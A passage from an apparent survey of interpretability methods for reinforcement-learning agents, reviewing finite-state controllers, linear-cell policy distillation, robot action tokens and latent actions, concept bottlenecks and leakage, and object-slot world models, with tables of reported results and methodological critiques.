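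This is the clearest case so far of discreteness making an agent easier to understand. The machine has a finite number of branches, so the researchers could list them all, delete them one at a time, and say exactly where the agent should go instead. A continuous recurrent state has no such list. However, the networks were continuous and the researchers made them discrete to study them, so the benefit did not come from a codebook that the agent had learned to use.

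The Atari result is also less surprising because these versions of the games are deterministic, meaning that the same moves always lead to the same outcome. If the policy is deterministic too, anyone could record its moves in one game and replay them for the same score. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that an open-loop policy must exist for any deterministic game. Pruning also showed that the learned branches were interchangeable. In Pong, for instance, the same loop worked from both starting positions of the ball.

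Pruning tests whether a branch affects the score, but a branch that doesn't affect the score can still help explain a decision. Before pruning, the Pong machine chose its loop by the position of the ball, so a correct explanation of that choice has to mention the ball. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The temperature explains the driver's choice, even though the driver would have done just as well without checking it.

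### Chance, size and fidelity

In versions of Atari with random events, different episodes mostly passed through different states, so the machines had many separate paths and few shared decision points. Danesh and colleagues suggest that their method may divide the memory badly, or that the networks may really store many memorised sequences and follow whichever one best matches the current situation. Lunar Lander, which also involves chance, kept at least 92 per cent of its decision points.

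A machine can still be long after pruning removes every branch. The pruned Space Invaders machines have more than 1,300 states, each with an action. A reader can see which button the agent presses at each step, and that it would press the same button whatever appeared on the screen. The machine doesn't show why that sequence of moves scores well.

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) obtained much smaller machines in tasks with chance and hidden information. They point out that rounding each memory unit separately, as Koul and colleagues do, makes the number of possible states grow exponentially with the number of units. They instead fix the number of memory states in advance and train a second network to imitate the policy using only that many states. In their machines, the action depends on both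 the memory state and the current observation.

Three memory states were often enough to nearly match the original policy. In a pursuit task called evade, the original policy succeeded 85 per cent of the time and the three-state machine 84 per cent. In a maze, the original policy's value was 8.86 and the machine's was 8.54. Yet evade has about 158,000 possible observations, so a table of rules for the three states could have 474,000 rows. Hudák and colleagues wanted machines whose expected reward they could calculate exactly, and did not try to label the states.

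The machines were less faithful when one policy had to handle many variants of a task. In one such case, the gap between the network and the machine grew as the network improved, but it disappeared when the researchers gave the imitating network a continuous memory. The loss therefore came from restricting the memory to a few states, which suggests that the policy was using distinctions the machine could not store.

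A machine extracted from a network can perform a task perfectly without describing the network perfectly. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent networks to imitate recorded steps of addition, multiplication and general computation, without reinforcement learning. They proved that the machines they extracted carry out these procedures correctly on inputs of any length. They needed further assumptions to prove the same of the networks, and they checked those assumptions by experiment.

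### A simple formula in every cell

Many control policies need no memory, because each observation already lists the relevant positions and velocities. For such policies, recent work divides the space of observations into cells and gives each cell its own linear formula for the action.

*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) gives each cell a reference point and assigns each observation to the cell with the nearest point. This is the nearest-code step of vector quantisation, except that the code only selects a formula, which is then applied to the observation's original values.

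A follow-up paper, *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026), includes a policy for Mountain Car with only three cells. In this task, a car in a valley has to reverse up the left slope to gain enough speed to climb the right one. The position x runs from −1.2 to 0.6, the velocity v from −0.07 to 0.07, and the force from −1 (full power left) to 1 (full power right).

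In each cell, the force is a weighted sum of x and v plus a constant.

| | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of reference point | −0.880 | −0.573 | −0.175 |
| Velocity of reference point | 0.002 | 0 | 0.044 |
| Weight on x | −8.972 | −1.846 | 0 |
| Weight on v | 30.034 | 39.945 | 0 |
| Constant | −6.660 | −1.567 | 1 |

A person can check the whole strategy with a calculator. A car at rest at x = −0.5 is in the middle cell, where the formula gives 0.923 − 1.567 = −0.64, so the car pushes left. If it passes the same place at a velocity of 0.03, the velocity adds 1.20 and raises the force to 0.55, so the car pushes right. When the car is at rest at x = −0.9, high on the left-hand slope, the left cell's formula gives 1.41, which exceeds the limit, so the car pushes right at full power. In the right cell, the car always pushes right at full power.

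The cells themselves are harder to interpret. Position varies about 13 times as much as velocity in these units, so the nearest point depends almost entirely on position, and measuring velocity in other units could change the cells' boundaries. BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, has 24 observed quantities, and Deproost and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what its cells have in common.

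*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) instead defines cells with explicit conditions, each comparing a weighted sum of the observed quantities with a threshold. It repeatedly splits the space using these conditions, then merges neighbouring cells that can share a formula. This reduced one Mountain Car policy to two rules, which performed as well as the original network.

The table compares the three methods on some of their tasks. For ORCAID, the cell count is the maximum possible before merging. For the 2025 method, the cell counts come from its best policies, but the returns are averages over all its policies.

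| Method | Task | Cells | Share of original return kept | Mean squared error of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point, 2025 | SimpleGoal (navigation) | 13 | 76% | Not reported |
| Nearest point, 2025 | Mountain Car | 32 | 100% | Not reported |
| Nearest point, 2026 | SimpleGoal | 3.6 on average | 89% | Not reported |
| Nearest point, 2026 | Mountain Car | 5.8 on average | 97% | Not reported |
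| Nearest point, 2026 | Lunar Lander | 55.9 on average | 96% | Not reported |
| Nearest point, 2026 | BipedalWalker | 116.7 on average | 72% | Not reported |
| ORCAID | Mountain Car | Up to 8 | 98% | 0.017 |
| ORCAID | Lunar Lander | Up to 16 | 90% | 0.071 |
| ORCAID | Hopper (one-legged robot) | Up to 16 | 89% | 0.051 |
| ORCAID | Half Cheetah (running robot) | Up to 64 | 78% | 0.051 |

The copies are good in simple tasks but noticeably worse for running and walking robots. In SimpleGoal, the agent has to walk around a pit. About 13 per cent of runs with the 2025 method had unusually low returns, averaging −8.0, and Deproost and colleagues observed that the agent sometimes failed to avoid the pit.

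Adding cells does not guarantee a better copy. The 2026 method adds them where the original agent's critic, a network that estimates future reward, gives the copy's actions the lowest values. In BipedalWalker, this method earned an average return of 226 with 117 cells, while a version that placed new cells at random earned 195 with 364. However, because the method does not compare the copy's action with the original's, it can add a cell for a state where the copy already acts correctly but no action leads to much reward.

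A policy that matches the original's actions closely on average can still perform much worse. When balancing a double pendulum, ORCAID and an older rule-learning method, Cubist, both matched the original's actions with an error of 0.012, but ORCAID earned 103 per cent of the original's return and Cubist only 69 per cent. Small errors at the wrong moments can send the pendulum into positions that the original policy would never have reached.

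Such rules can become too large to read. The ORCAID model for Half Cheetah contains on average about 3,200 coefficients and conditions, compared with 24 for Mountain Car. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models judge how understandable the rules were and left a study with human participants to future work.

They also used the rules to intervene on the original networks. They mirrored a rule's conditions so that it applied to the opposite body position, and let it override the network there. In Swimmer, a task with a simulated swimming robot, this raised the return by up to 4.2 per cent, which suggests that the network had not fully learned that the robot's body is symmetrical.

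## Do action tokens reveal what an agent is about to do?

The rules and tables that researchers extract from a policy are easy to check partly because their outputs have known meanings, such as "press up" or a force of −0.64. Atari agents already have named actions. A robot arm needs several continuous numbers at every step, and many recent systems convert these numbers into tokens so that a network built like a language model can predict them. One group of tokens can cover the next 20 steps of movement, so anyone who could read it would know what the robot was about to do.

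### From movements to tokens

The simplest method divides the range of each number into, say, 256 equal bins. If a joint's target angle is scaled to run from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide, and bin 192 (counting from 0) always means a target between 0.500 and 0.508. An engineer fixes this meaning before training, so nobody has to work it out afterward. But an arm with seven numbers per step needs 140 tokens for 20 steps, and each token describes only a tiny part of the movement.

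*Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) compares bins with shorter encodings. One, FAST, describes how each number changes over time as a sum of slow and fast waves, then merges frequent combinations into single tokens. The paper's own method, CATOK, learns a codebook of 4,096 codes by vector quantisation and represents the same 140 numbers with 16 tokens.

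The bins have the clearest meaning, but policies performed much worse with them than with FAST or CATOK. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, a policy succeeded 68.7 per cent of the time with bins, 95.5 per cent with FAST and 95.9 per cent with CATOK. Another learned method, OAT, reached only 57.1 per cent, so learned codes do not guarantee good performance.

Learned tokens can describe either the robot's commands or the change between two video frames. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Tokens*, set out both versions, which in simplified form are

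$$\text{commands:}\quad z=\mathrm{VQ}\bigl(E(a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1})\bigr),\qquad \hat a=D(z)$$

$$\text{video:}\quad z=\mathrm{VQ}\bigl(E(o_t,o_{t+\delta})\bigr),\qquad \hat o_{t+\delta}=D(o_t,z)$$

Here E is an encoder, VQ is the nearest-code step and D is a decoder. The tokens z must contain enough information for D to reconstruct H commands in the first version, and to reconstruct a later frame in the second, where D is also given the earlier frame.

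Researchers call the second kind of representation a latent action. It requires no record of motor commands, so a system can learn it from ordinary videos of people. But its codes represent whatever changed between the frames, which may include a moving camera or a shadow. *CARE* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem. A latent action also cannot move a robot until further training connects it to the robot's commands.

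Some latent actions are continuous. *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey, describes methods that keep a finite codebook but pass on a weighted mixture of its entries, which can vary continuously. In other systems, the "tokens" are continuous vectors.

Even when a code reproduces a command accurately, we may not be able to tell from it what the command will do. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Preserving Action Quantization*, point out that a robot can push an object to the same place with different movements, while a tiny change in force can topple a balanced pole. They therefore built a codebook of outcomes, in which each of eight codes, given the current state, decodes to a predicted sequence of future states. A second model then finds commands that should produce that sequence. A person could draw all eight predicted futures and see which one the robot had chosen.

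### How a policy chooses among tokens

In CATOK, the policy receives camera images, an instruction and sometimes the robot's position. It outputs a probability for each of the 4,096 codes and selects one as the first token. It then selects the other 15 the same way, each time taking the earlier tokens into account. A frozen decoder turns the finished sequence into movements. The decoder receives nothing else from the policy, so the tokens determine the movement, apart from any random noise the decoder starts from.

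In other designs, the token does not determine the movement. Lin and colleagues train a network to predict tokens, but the part that computes the robot's commands uses the continuous activations behind those predictions, along with image features and the robot's state. Two situations could produce the same predicted tokens but different movements. *CoBoVLA* (2026), a paper on interpretable robot manipulation, describes each segment of movement with two codes, each from a list of 32. A person could label all 1,024 pairs in about 85 hours, at five minutes each. But the part that carries out the movement also uses the camera images, so a label could describe only the movement a pair usually leads to.

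Most of these robot policies learned by imitation. They were trained to predict what a demonstrator did next and received no reward for completing the task. Sun and colleagues also learned their codes from demonstrations, but their robot then searches for the code sequence with the highest estimated return. CARE, WALA and LAPT-Scale, discussed below, are imitation systems too. Evidence from imitation systems shows what tokens can represent, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning might use its tokens differently.

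Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GPC*, provide one of the clearer examples of action tokens learned through reinforcement learning. They trained a simulated human body to reproduce more than 600 hours of recorded motion, with a reward for staying close to the recording. An encoder turns the upcoming poses into 40 numbers and rounds each to one of nine levels:

$$\hat z=\mathrm{round}\bigl(4\tanh(z)\bigr)\in\{-4,-3,\dots,4\}$$

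A decoder then combines the rounded numbers with the body's current state to set target angles for the joints. Both the encoder and the decoder learned from the reward. When the researchers instead trained the encoder on the recordings alone and froze it, the average error in joint position rose from 35 to 78 millimetres. A third network later learned by imitation to generate the tokens without a recording to follow. Further reinforcement learning adapted it to tasks such as reaching a target.

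To shorten the sequence, the researchers pack each group of five numbers into one token, which gives eight tokens with 9⁵ = 59,049 possible values each. Labelling every value of one token would take about 4,900 hours at five minutes per value, and each of the eight positions would need its own labels because it covers different numbers. Even then, the same tokens would produce different joint targets in a standing body and a falling one. The researchers evaluated how well the body moved and did not evaluate what individual tokens meant.

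### Predicting the task from latent actions

One way to test whether latent actions are meaningful is to see if a classifier can tell from them which task the robot is performing. Shi and colleagues did this in the CARE study, using the ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite. They gave the classifier the first frame of an episode and nine latent actions.

| What the classifier received | Form of the latent actions | Accuracy |
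|---|---|---|
| First frame only | – | 31.0% |
| First frame and nine LAPA latent actions | Discrete | 64.1% |
| First frame and nine CoMo latent actions | Continuous | 71.2% |
| First frame and nine CARE latent actions | Continuous | 84.2% |
| First frame and the nine real frames that followed | – | 80.4% |

LAPA, the discrete system, came last, but the systems differ in much more than discreteness. LAPA learns by predicting the next frame's pixels. CoMo replaces the codebook with a different encoder, which uses attention to extract the change between frames. CARE uses a seven-billion-parameter language model as its encoder and learns to predict both the next frame's features and the movement of 256 points across the image. The study has no version of CARE with a codebook, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from discreteness.

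CARE's encoder also takes the task instruction as input. Its latent actions could therefore contain information from the instruction, which would make the task easy to predict whether or not they described any movement. This might explain why they predicted the task better than the real frames did. Shi and colleagues do not report a control with the instruction removed.

Their other test avoids some of this problem by predicting the robot's recorded actions instead of the task. CARE had the lowest error in three of LIBERO's four suites and CoMo in the fourth. LAPA, the one discrete system, usually had the highest error, but in the suite of long tasks its error was 0.741, slightly below the 0.754 of CoMo, which is continuous.

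### The same latent before and after quantisation

*WALA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison. WALA uses continuous latent actions, but the researchers also probed two systems with codebooks, UniVLA and Moto. They trained linear probes to predict a robot's recorded movements from each system's latent, both just before and just after the latent was replaced with its nearest code. The encoder and videos were the same both times, so the comparison isolates what quantisation removes.

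The table gives the mean squared error on three robot datasets. Always predicting the average movement would score about 1, and lower is better.

| What the probe received | RoboCasa | RoboTwin | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA, before quantisation | 0.688 | 0.492 | 0.500 |
| UniVLA, after quantisation | 0.867 | 0.787 | 0.828 |
| Moto, before quantisation | 0.747 | 0.472 | 0.423 |
| Moto, after quantisation | 0.817 | 0.541 | 0.538 |
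| Features of the current picture only | 0.657 | 0.587 | 0.541 |
| Current picture and Moto, after quantisation | 0.660 | 0.448 | 0.387 |

Quantisation increased the error in all six comparisons, so it discarded some information about the movement. Adding Moto's codes to the current picture improved the prediction in two of the three datasets, but not in RoboCasa.

These results show how much a linear probe can recover, not how easily a person can read the latent. Someone might still prefer 128 imprecise codes to a precise vector of real numbers, but they would learn less from the codes about what the robot was about to do.

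*LAPT-Scale* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in models trained on videos of people's hands at work. A linear probe identified the person's action correctly 23.2 per cent of the time from a codebook model's latents, and 67.5 per cent from the latents of a continuous model trained mainly to reconstruct the next frame. With extra training terms for appearance and motion, the continuous model reached 71.3 per cent. However, the codebook model's reconstructed frames were blurred and had misplaced hands. It may have been an unusually poor tokeniser, so the gap may not apply to codebooks in general.

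### Swapping and removing latent actions

CATOK, WALA and LAPT-Scale all come with experiments that change the latent action and observe the result. Only CATOK's latents are discrete.

| System | What the researchers changed | What they examined | Did the predicted content appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATOK | One token, swapped or removed | How far the decoded movement deviated | Partly: the level of detail, not the donor's movement |
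| WALA | All latent vectors, swapped or set to zero | Error in the forecast of the scene | Not scored |
| LAPT-Scale | The latent action, replaced with one from another video | Pictures of the forecast | Apparently, in three examples |

CATOK replaced one token with the token at the same position in another movement, then measured how much the decoded movement changed. It did not test whether the result came to resemble the other movement, so the swaps show that tokens affect the movement but not what any of them means. Removing tokens was more informative, because it showed that early tokens mainly affected the gripper and the broad course of the movement, while late ones affected finer details of the joints' paths. This fits the intended order from coarse to fine, but it describes only what each position in the sequence affects, not how code 12 differs from code 3,000 at the same position.

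The decoder's design also accounts for part of the pattern. It turns noise into a movement in stages and hides more of the early tokens as it goes. Halfway through, it has hidden the first eight of the 16 tokens, so swapping one of them cannot affect that stage. When the policy controls a robot, the decoder runs in a single step, so a map of each token's influence at different stages does not directly describe the deployed system.

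In WALA, the continuous latent vectors feed two networks, one that computes the robot's actions and one that forecasts changes in the scene. Liu and colleagues altered the vectors only in the forecasting network's input. Replacing them with vectors from another episode of the same task raised the prediction loss by 190 per cent, vectors from a different task raised it by 248 per cent, and zeros raised it by 181 per cent. This shows that the network relies on the vectors. But the researchers compared each altered forecast only with the original episode's future, so a forecast that perfectly followed the movement in the episode the new vectors came from would also have scored badly. Comparing the forecasts with that movement as well would have tested what the vectors encode.

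In one pictured example, zeroing the vectors left the forecast nearly motionless, as expected if the vectors represented motion. Swapping them made the wrong regions change. Neither test shows whether changing the vectors would change the robot's actions, because the action network received the original vectors throughout.

The LAPT-Scale experiment comes closest to testing whether changing a latent action has the predicted effect. Xiang and colleagues kept the scene from one video and inserted the latent action from another. In the three examples they print, the hand and object start to move more like those in the second video, while the scene stays largely the same. This is the expected kind of change, but the researchers did not score it, and three examples can't show how often it happens. Changing a latent action also cannot change what a robot does, because the policy learns to predict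 latent actions only in its first stage of training and later outputs the robot's commands directly.

Moto does have a codebook, and some evidence suggests that its codes affect the actions. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) reports that running a trained policy's codes through lower-precision arithmetic moved the predicted arm actions by 60 per cent of their size, although the lower precision also changed the decoder. Nobody had predicted a particular movement, so this result too doesn't confirm what the codes mean. The study also compared two versions of the tokeniser, whose codes agreed on only 4.1 per cent of tokens even after the best possible relabelling. Chance agreement was 3.9 per cent, so the meanings of one version's codes would not carry over to the other.

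### Messages between agents

Agents can also use codes to send each other messages. In *AI Mother Tongue*, Liu (2025) trained two agents by reinforcement learning to play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each agent produced a short sequence of codes from a shared codebook. Liu argues that these sequences carry the agents' intentions and that a person can interpret them.

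The clearest part of the codes' meaning comes from a hand-written rule. The program counts a sequence as "cooperate" if its first code's number is in the lower half of the codebook, and as "defect" otherwise. This rule guarantees a correlation between an agent's codes and its own action, so the correlation is no evidence that the agents invented a language.

The agents also had little need to communicate. Training used their combined reward, which was 8 or 10 points if both cooperated, 3 or 4 if only one did, and 0 if neither did. Each agent therefore did best by cooperating, whatever the other did. The second agent also received the image and label that the first one saw, so it could ignore the message.

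After about 200 rounds, the agents settled on one "cooperate" sequence and used it almost every time. A receiver can't learn anything about the current situation from a message that never changes. Liu speculates that other sequences might have stood for subtler strategies, such as pretending to defect before cooperating. Plots of how often each sequence occurs can't test this idea. An experimenter would need to swap the message while keeping the image and label fixed, then check whether the second agent responded as the proposed meaning implied.

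### Which token, but not why

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup, and one of its tokens reliably means "move the gripper left". When the token appears, an observer knows what the robot will do next, but not why. The policy could produce the same token and movement because the cup is on the left, because there is an obstacle on the right, or because the demonstrators usually started by moving left.

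An experimenter can tell these explanations apart only by changing the scene, as Atrey and colleagues did in Atari games, and checking whether the token changes. A list of action tokens contains only the outcomes, while a finite-state machine's table also shows which observation leads to which next state.

Action tokens can therefore pass the test of reach more easily than observation codes, because they come at the end of the decision and some of them are direct commands to the decoder. When the policy generates tokens in order, earlier ones can partly explain later ones, but the first token still comes from continuous activations computed from the images and the instruction.

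Sun and colleagues' robot can reveal somewhat more, because its search compares sequences of its eight codes and estimates the return from each option. A record of the search could show that the robot rejected one push because it expected another to bring the object closer to the goal. This would explain the choice as well as describe it, provided that those predictions and estimates determined the choice. But the explanation comes from the explicit search rather than the discrete codes, and a search over a few continuous candidate movements could produce the same kind of record.

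An observer doesn't always need tokens to find out what a robot will do. If a policy outputs the next 20 target positions as real numbers, a person can plot them before the robot moves. Tokens could make it easier to group similar movements or search a long recording for them, but only if each token consistently refers to the same kind of movement.

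## What has to be added to discreteness to give codes a stable meaning?

The numbered bins are the easiest action tokens to read because an engineer fixes what each bin means before training. Nothing fixes the meaning of an IRIS code, and Eaton and colleagues attributed this partly to the training, which never rewards the network for giving each object its own code. If they are right, codes need a training signal that ties them to concepts. But researchers can add such a signal to a continuous latent too, so it isn't obvious that discreteness still matters once the signal is there.

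### Policies that decide from named concepts

The most direct signal is a label. A concept bottleneck splits the policy into two parts:

$$\hat c=g(s),\qquad a\sim f(\hat c)$$

The first part, g, takes the state s as input and predicts concepts that people chose in advance, such as whether a door is open. The second part, f, selects the action from those predictions alone. Training penalises g whenever a prediction differs from the true label. The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) contrasts this approach with codebooks, which separate concepts through their structure alone.

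In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) tested such policies in five environments. Labeling is the main burden, and an earlier method needed between 1 and 15 million labels. LICORICE collects labels mainly for frames on which several copies of the concept predictor give different predictions. It then freezes g and trains f by reinforcement learning. The table compares the resulting policy's reward with that of a policy trained on the true concepts.

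| Environment | Concepts | Labels used | Share of reference reward | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 4, continuous | 500 | 100% | 0.02 (mean squared error) |
| DoorKey | 12, discrete | 300 | 99% | 5% |
| DynamicObstacles | 11, discrete | 300 | 99% | 0% |
| Boxing | 8, discrete | 3,000 | 100% | 5% |
| Pong | 7, discrete | 5,000 | Nearly 100% | Below 25% |

In CartPole and Pong, the reference policy earned the maximum possible reward, so deciding from named concepts barely reduced reward. CartPole's concepts are real numbers, so a unit can have a name without being discrete. In Boxing, each "discrete" concept can take 160 or 210 values, so it works much like a real number too.

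Ye and colleagues also edited the concepts. When they corrupted the predictions, for example by randomly changing each discrete concept one time in five, the reward fell. It rose again as they restored the true values one concept at a time. In DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, they show two situations in which correcting a single concept, whether the door is open, was enough to correct the action. These edits had known meanings and affected the agent's actions, which nobody has shown for a code in IRIS.

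### Choosing concepts that matter to the decision

A concept can have a clear name and still be useless for explaining a decision, like the score in Pong. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to measure this. Two states with the same concept values look identical to f, so the policy has to treat them alike. The worst damage this can do is the abstraction error:

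$$\epsilon=\max_{g(s)=g(s')}\;\max_a\;\bigl|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)\bigr|$$

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward after an agent takes action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. If the only concept in Pong were the score, a frame with the ball above the paddle could have the same description as one with the ball below it. Moving up is good in the first frame and bad in the second, so ε would be large. Adding the concept "ball above paddle" would give the two frames different descriptions.

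Raman and colleagues prove that the lost reward is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to future rewards. At a typical γ of 0.99, this is 20,000ε, too loose to predict the actual loss. The experiments are more useful. Their algorithm picks yes-or-no concepts from a prewritten list (228 for Pong) so that states needing different actions get different descriptions. When the concept predictions were perfect, it beat three simpler selection methods in four of five tasks, though it did poorly in Pong.

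The concepts also have to be numerous and accurate enough. In CartPole, policies with two concepts scored at most 38 out of 100, and policies whose concepts were 85 per cent accurate scored at most 43. Policies with three concepts at 95 per cent accuracy scored 77. In Pong and an insulin-dosing task, even 95 per cent accuracy was not enough for near-optimal reward.

### When a unit carries more than its name

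A unit can pass on information that its name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, demonstrate it with a task whose answer is "yes" if either of two facts is true. In a game, the rule might be to retreat if an enemy is near or health is low. Suppose the four possible situations are equally common, and a unit named "enemy near" produces these outputs:

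| Enemy near? | Health low? | Should retreat? | Output of "enemy near" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.3 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

Reading outputs above 0.5 as "yes" always gives the right answer about whether an enemy is near. Yet a policy could make every decision from this unit alone, by retreating whenever the output exceeds 0.2. Knowing whether an enemy is near provides 0.31 bits of information about whether to retreat. The unit's output provides all 0.81 bits needed to determine the decision, and the extra 0.5 bits come from information about health.

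Leakage also gives edits unintended effects. When health is low and no enemy is near, a person might set the unit to 0, the correct value for "no enemy". The policy would then stop retreating, even though the edit added no new information about enemies.

Rounding the output to 0 or 1 closes this channel, because 0.1 and 0.3 both become 0. Discreteness helps here only because the unit already has a name. Parisini and colleagues rule out leakage for binary concepts only if the concept predictor is also trained separately from the part that makes the decision. Otherwise, joint training could make the predictor output 1 for "enemy" whenever health is low. That would lower the unit's accuracy, so someone could notice it, whereas the leak in the table leaves accuracy at 100 per cent. LICORICE removes much of this risk by freezing the concept predictor while the policy learns from reward.

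Leakage is more likely when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and if no concept covers this, the model may encode evidence of it in a unit named for something else.

In most realistic reinforcement-learning tasks, a predefined list of concepts is unlikely to cover everything relevant, according to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*. The paper therefore adds a layer of named concepts plus an unnamed remainder to a Dreamer world model. For each concept, a network computes one vector for "true" and one for "false" from the current latent, then blends them according to the predicted probability that the concept is true. The policy receives the blended vectors and the remainder.

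The tasks involve a robot arm that picks up objects, and the concepts record which objects are in the scene. The author chose the training settings partly to keep the concept predictions more than 80 per cent accurate, and expected that editing a concept would change the model's other predictions to match. Even if such edits work, controlling the arm also requires each object's location, which "present" or "absent" cannot convey. The location must be encoded in the real numbers of the vectors or in the unnamed remainder, so a full list of the concept values would not explain where the arm moves.

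*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes such bypasses as a direct route for leakage, but notes that removing them can make a model much worse at its task. Parisini and colleagues found that models with these blended vectors leak by design, because their accuracy depends on the extra information.

High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests image classifiers in a better way, by replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones. If a classifier uses what the concepts mean, its accuracy should not fall. Accuracy rose for three designs, including one with hard yes-or-no concepts, but fell sharply for one that had learned its concepts without human labels. Experimenters could run the same test on an agent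 and measure its reward instead of accuracy.

### Concepts without labels

An agent might also form useful concepts from reward alone. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) trains teams of agents without concept labels and assigns each learned concept a role afterwards, such as a particular enemy, a teammate or a type of unit. In one combat scenario, the team won every game. Forcing off either of two concepts left it with no wins in ten games, and forcing off either of two others left it with one.

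The agents clearly depended on these concepts, but a lost game doesn't confirm a label such as "enemy 2". If the label is right, switching the concept off should make the agents ignore enemy 2 but still respond to everyone else.

Pravetz tried to transfer unlabelled codes from one Go agent to another. Each agent had its own 64 clusters, so Pravetz matched them by similarity and let the second agent use the first one's policy. In one comparison, the second agent won 68.8 per cent of games with the matched clusters and 9.2 per cent when the cluster numbers stayed unmatched. This difference is weak evidence that the codes kept their meanings, because the opponent was so easy to exploit. With random matchings, the agent won 48.4 per cent of games on average, with individual results between 0 and 96 per cent. With a faulty matching that reduced the policy to one fixed action, it won 97.2 per cent.

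### A slot for each object

In Breakout, changing one IRIS token could move both the paddle and the ball. Object-based representations are meant to prevent this by giving each object its own vector, called a slot. In slot attention, a common design, the slots compete for regions of the image, and each slot collects features from the regions it wins. The network is trained to reconstruct or predict the scene from the slots, so nobody has to label the objects.

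Slots are normally continuous, but *Neural Language of Thought Models* quantises them by splitting each slot into blocks and choosing a code for each block. One code could then stand for an object's colour and another for its shape. The slots separate the ball from the paddle before any quantisation.

The slots are still unlabelled. In the standard design they are also interchangeable, so slot 3 may hold the ball in one episode and the paddle in the next. A person has to work out which object a slot holds, and the slot's numbers may mix the object's position with its colour or speed.

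*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of slots in planning. Causal-JEPA groups the features from a frozen image network into object slots. During training, an object's entire path is hidden, so the model has to infer that object's state from the others. In Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, this raised the success rate from 60.67 to 88.67 per cent. The baseline also used object slots, so the gain came from the training task and not from having slots. A higher success rate also doesn't show whether a person could interpret the slots.

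Slots would allow precise interventions. An experimenter could replace the ball's slot with the ball's slot from a frame where the ball is higher, then check whether the ball moves in the forecast, the paddle stays where it is, and the policy becomes more likely to choose "up".

### Sorting a latent by control and reward

Jha and colleagues' own method sorts information by its role in the task. They start with a pretrained world model whose "tokenizer" turns each video frame into 64 vectors of 64 numbers. Despite its name, the tokenizer has no codebook, and the numbers are continuous. The researchers freeze it and train four networks to re-encode its output as four groups of 16 vectors. For a robot that has to push a cube to a target, an ideal split might look like this:

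| | Relevant to reward | Irrelevant to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | The cube | The arm's shadow |
| Uncontrollable | The target | The wallpaper |

Only the two controllable groups receive the agent's action, and only the two reward-relevant groups feed a network that predicts the reward. The loss is

$$L=\|Q(z)-v\|^2+0.1\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(h(z_{\text{reward}}),\,r\bigr)$$

The first term makes the four groups z together retain enough information for a decoder Q to reconstruct the original latent v. The second makes the reward-relevant groups predict the reward r through a network h. CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how poorly the prediction fits.

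Jha and colleagues tested the grouping on two tasks, catching a ball in a cup and turning an object with a finger. They changed only the colours of the background and floor, keeping the starting states and actions the same. The reward-irrelevant groups accounted for 79 per cent of the change in the latent in the ball task and 74 per cent in the finger task, compared with 44 and 46 per cent for the corresponding parts of the original latent.

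The labels therefore describe a real tendency, but between a fifth and a quarter of an irrelevant change still reached the groups meant for reward. The test also measured only how much the numbers changed, not whether the predicted reward changed. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested a change that does affect reward, or checked whether the controllable groups capture what the action does. The loss also doesn't penalise reward information in the other groups.

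They then used the model to plan, choosing actions by the total reward it predicted. A score of 0 matches random actions and 1 matches an expert.

| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks seen in training | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| 6 altered versions of those tasks | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

Extra training without the grouping gave 0.167 on the familiar tasks, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. On the altered tasks, CausalDreamer did better when the background or the object changed and worse in all three mazes with a new layout. In the new environments, neither model planned meaningfully better than random. Jha and colleagues report no significance tests, so the smaller differences may be noise.

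Even perfectly sorted groups would not fully explain this agent's choices. The planner relies on rewards predicted by another part of the model, and that part can use all four groups, so wallpaper could still influence a plan through the groups labelled "irrelevant".

### Tokens that turn back into words

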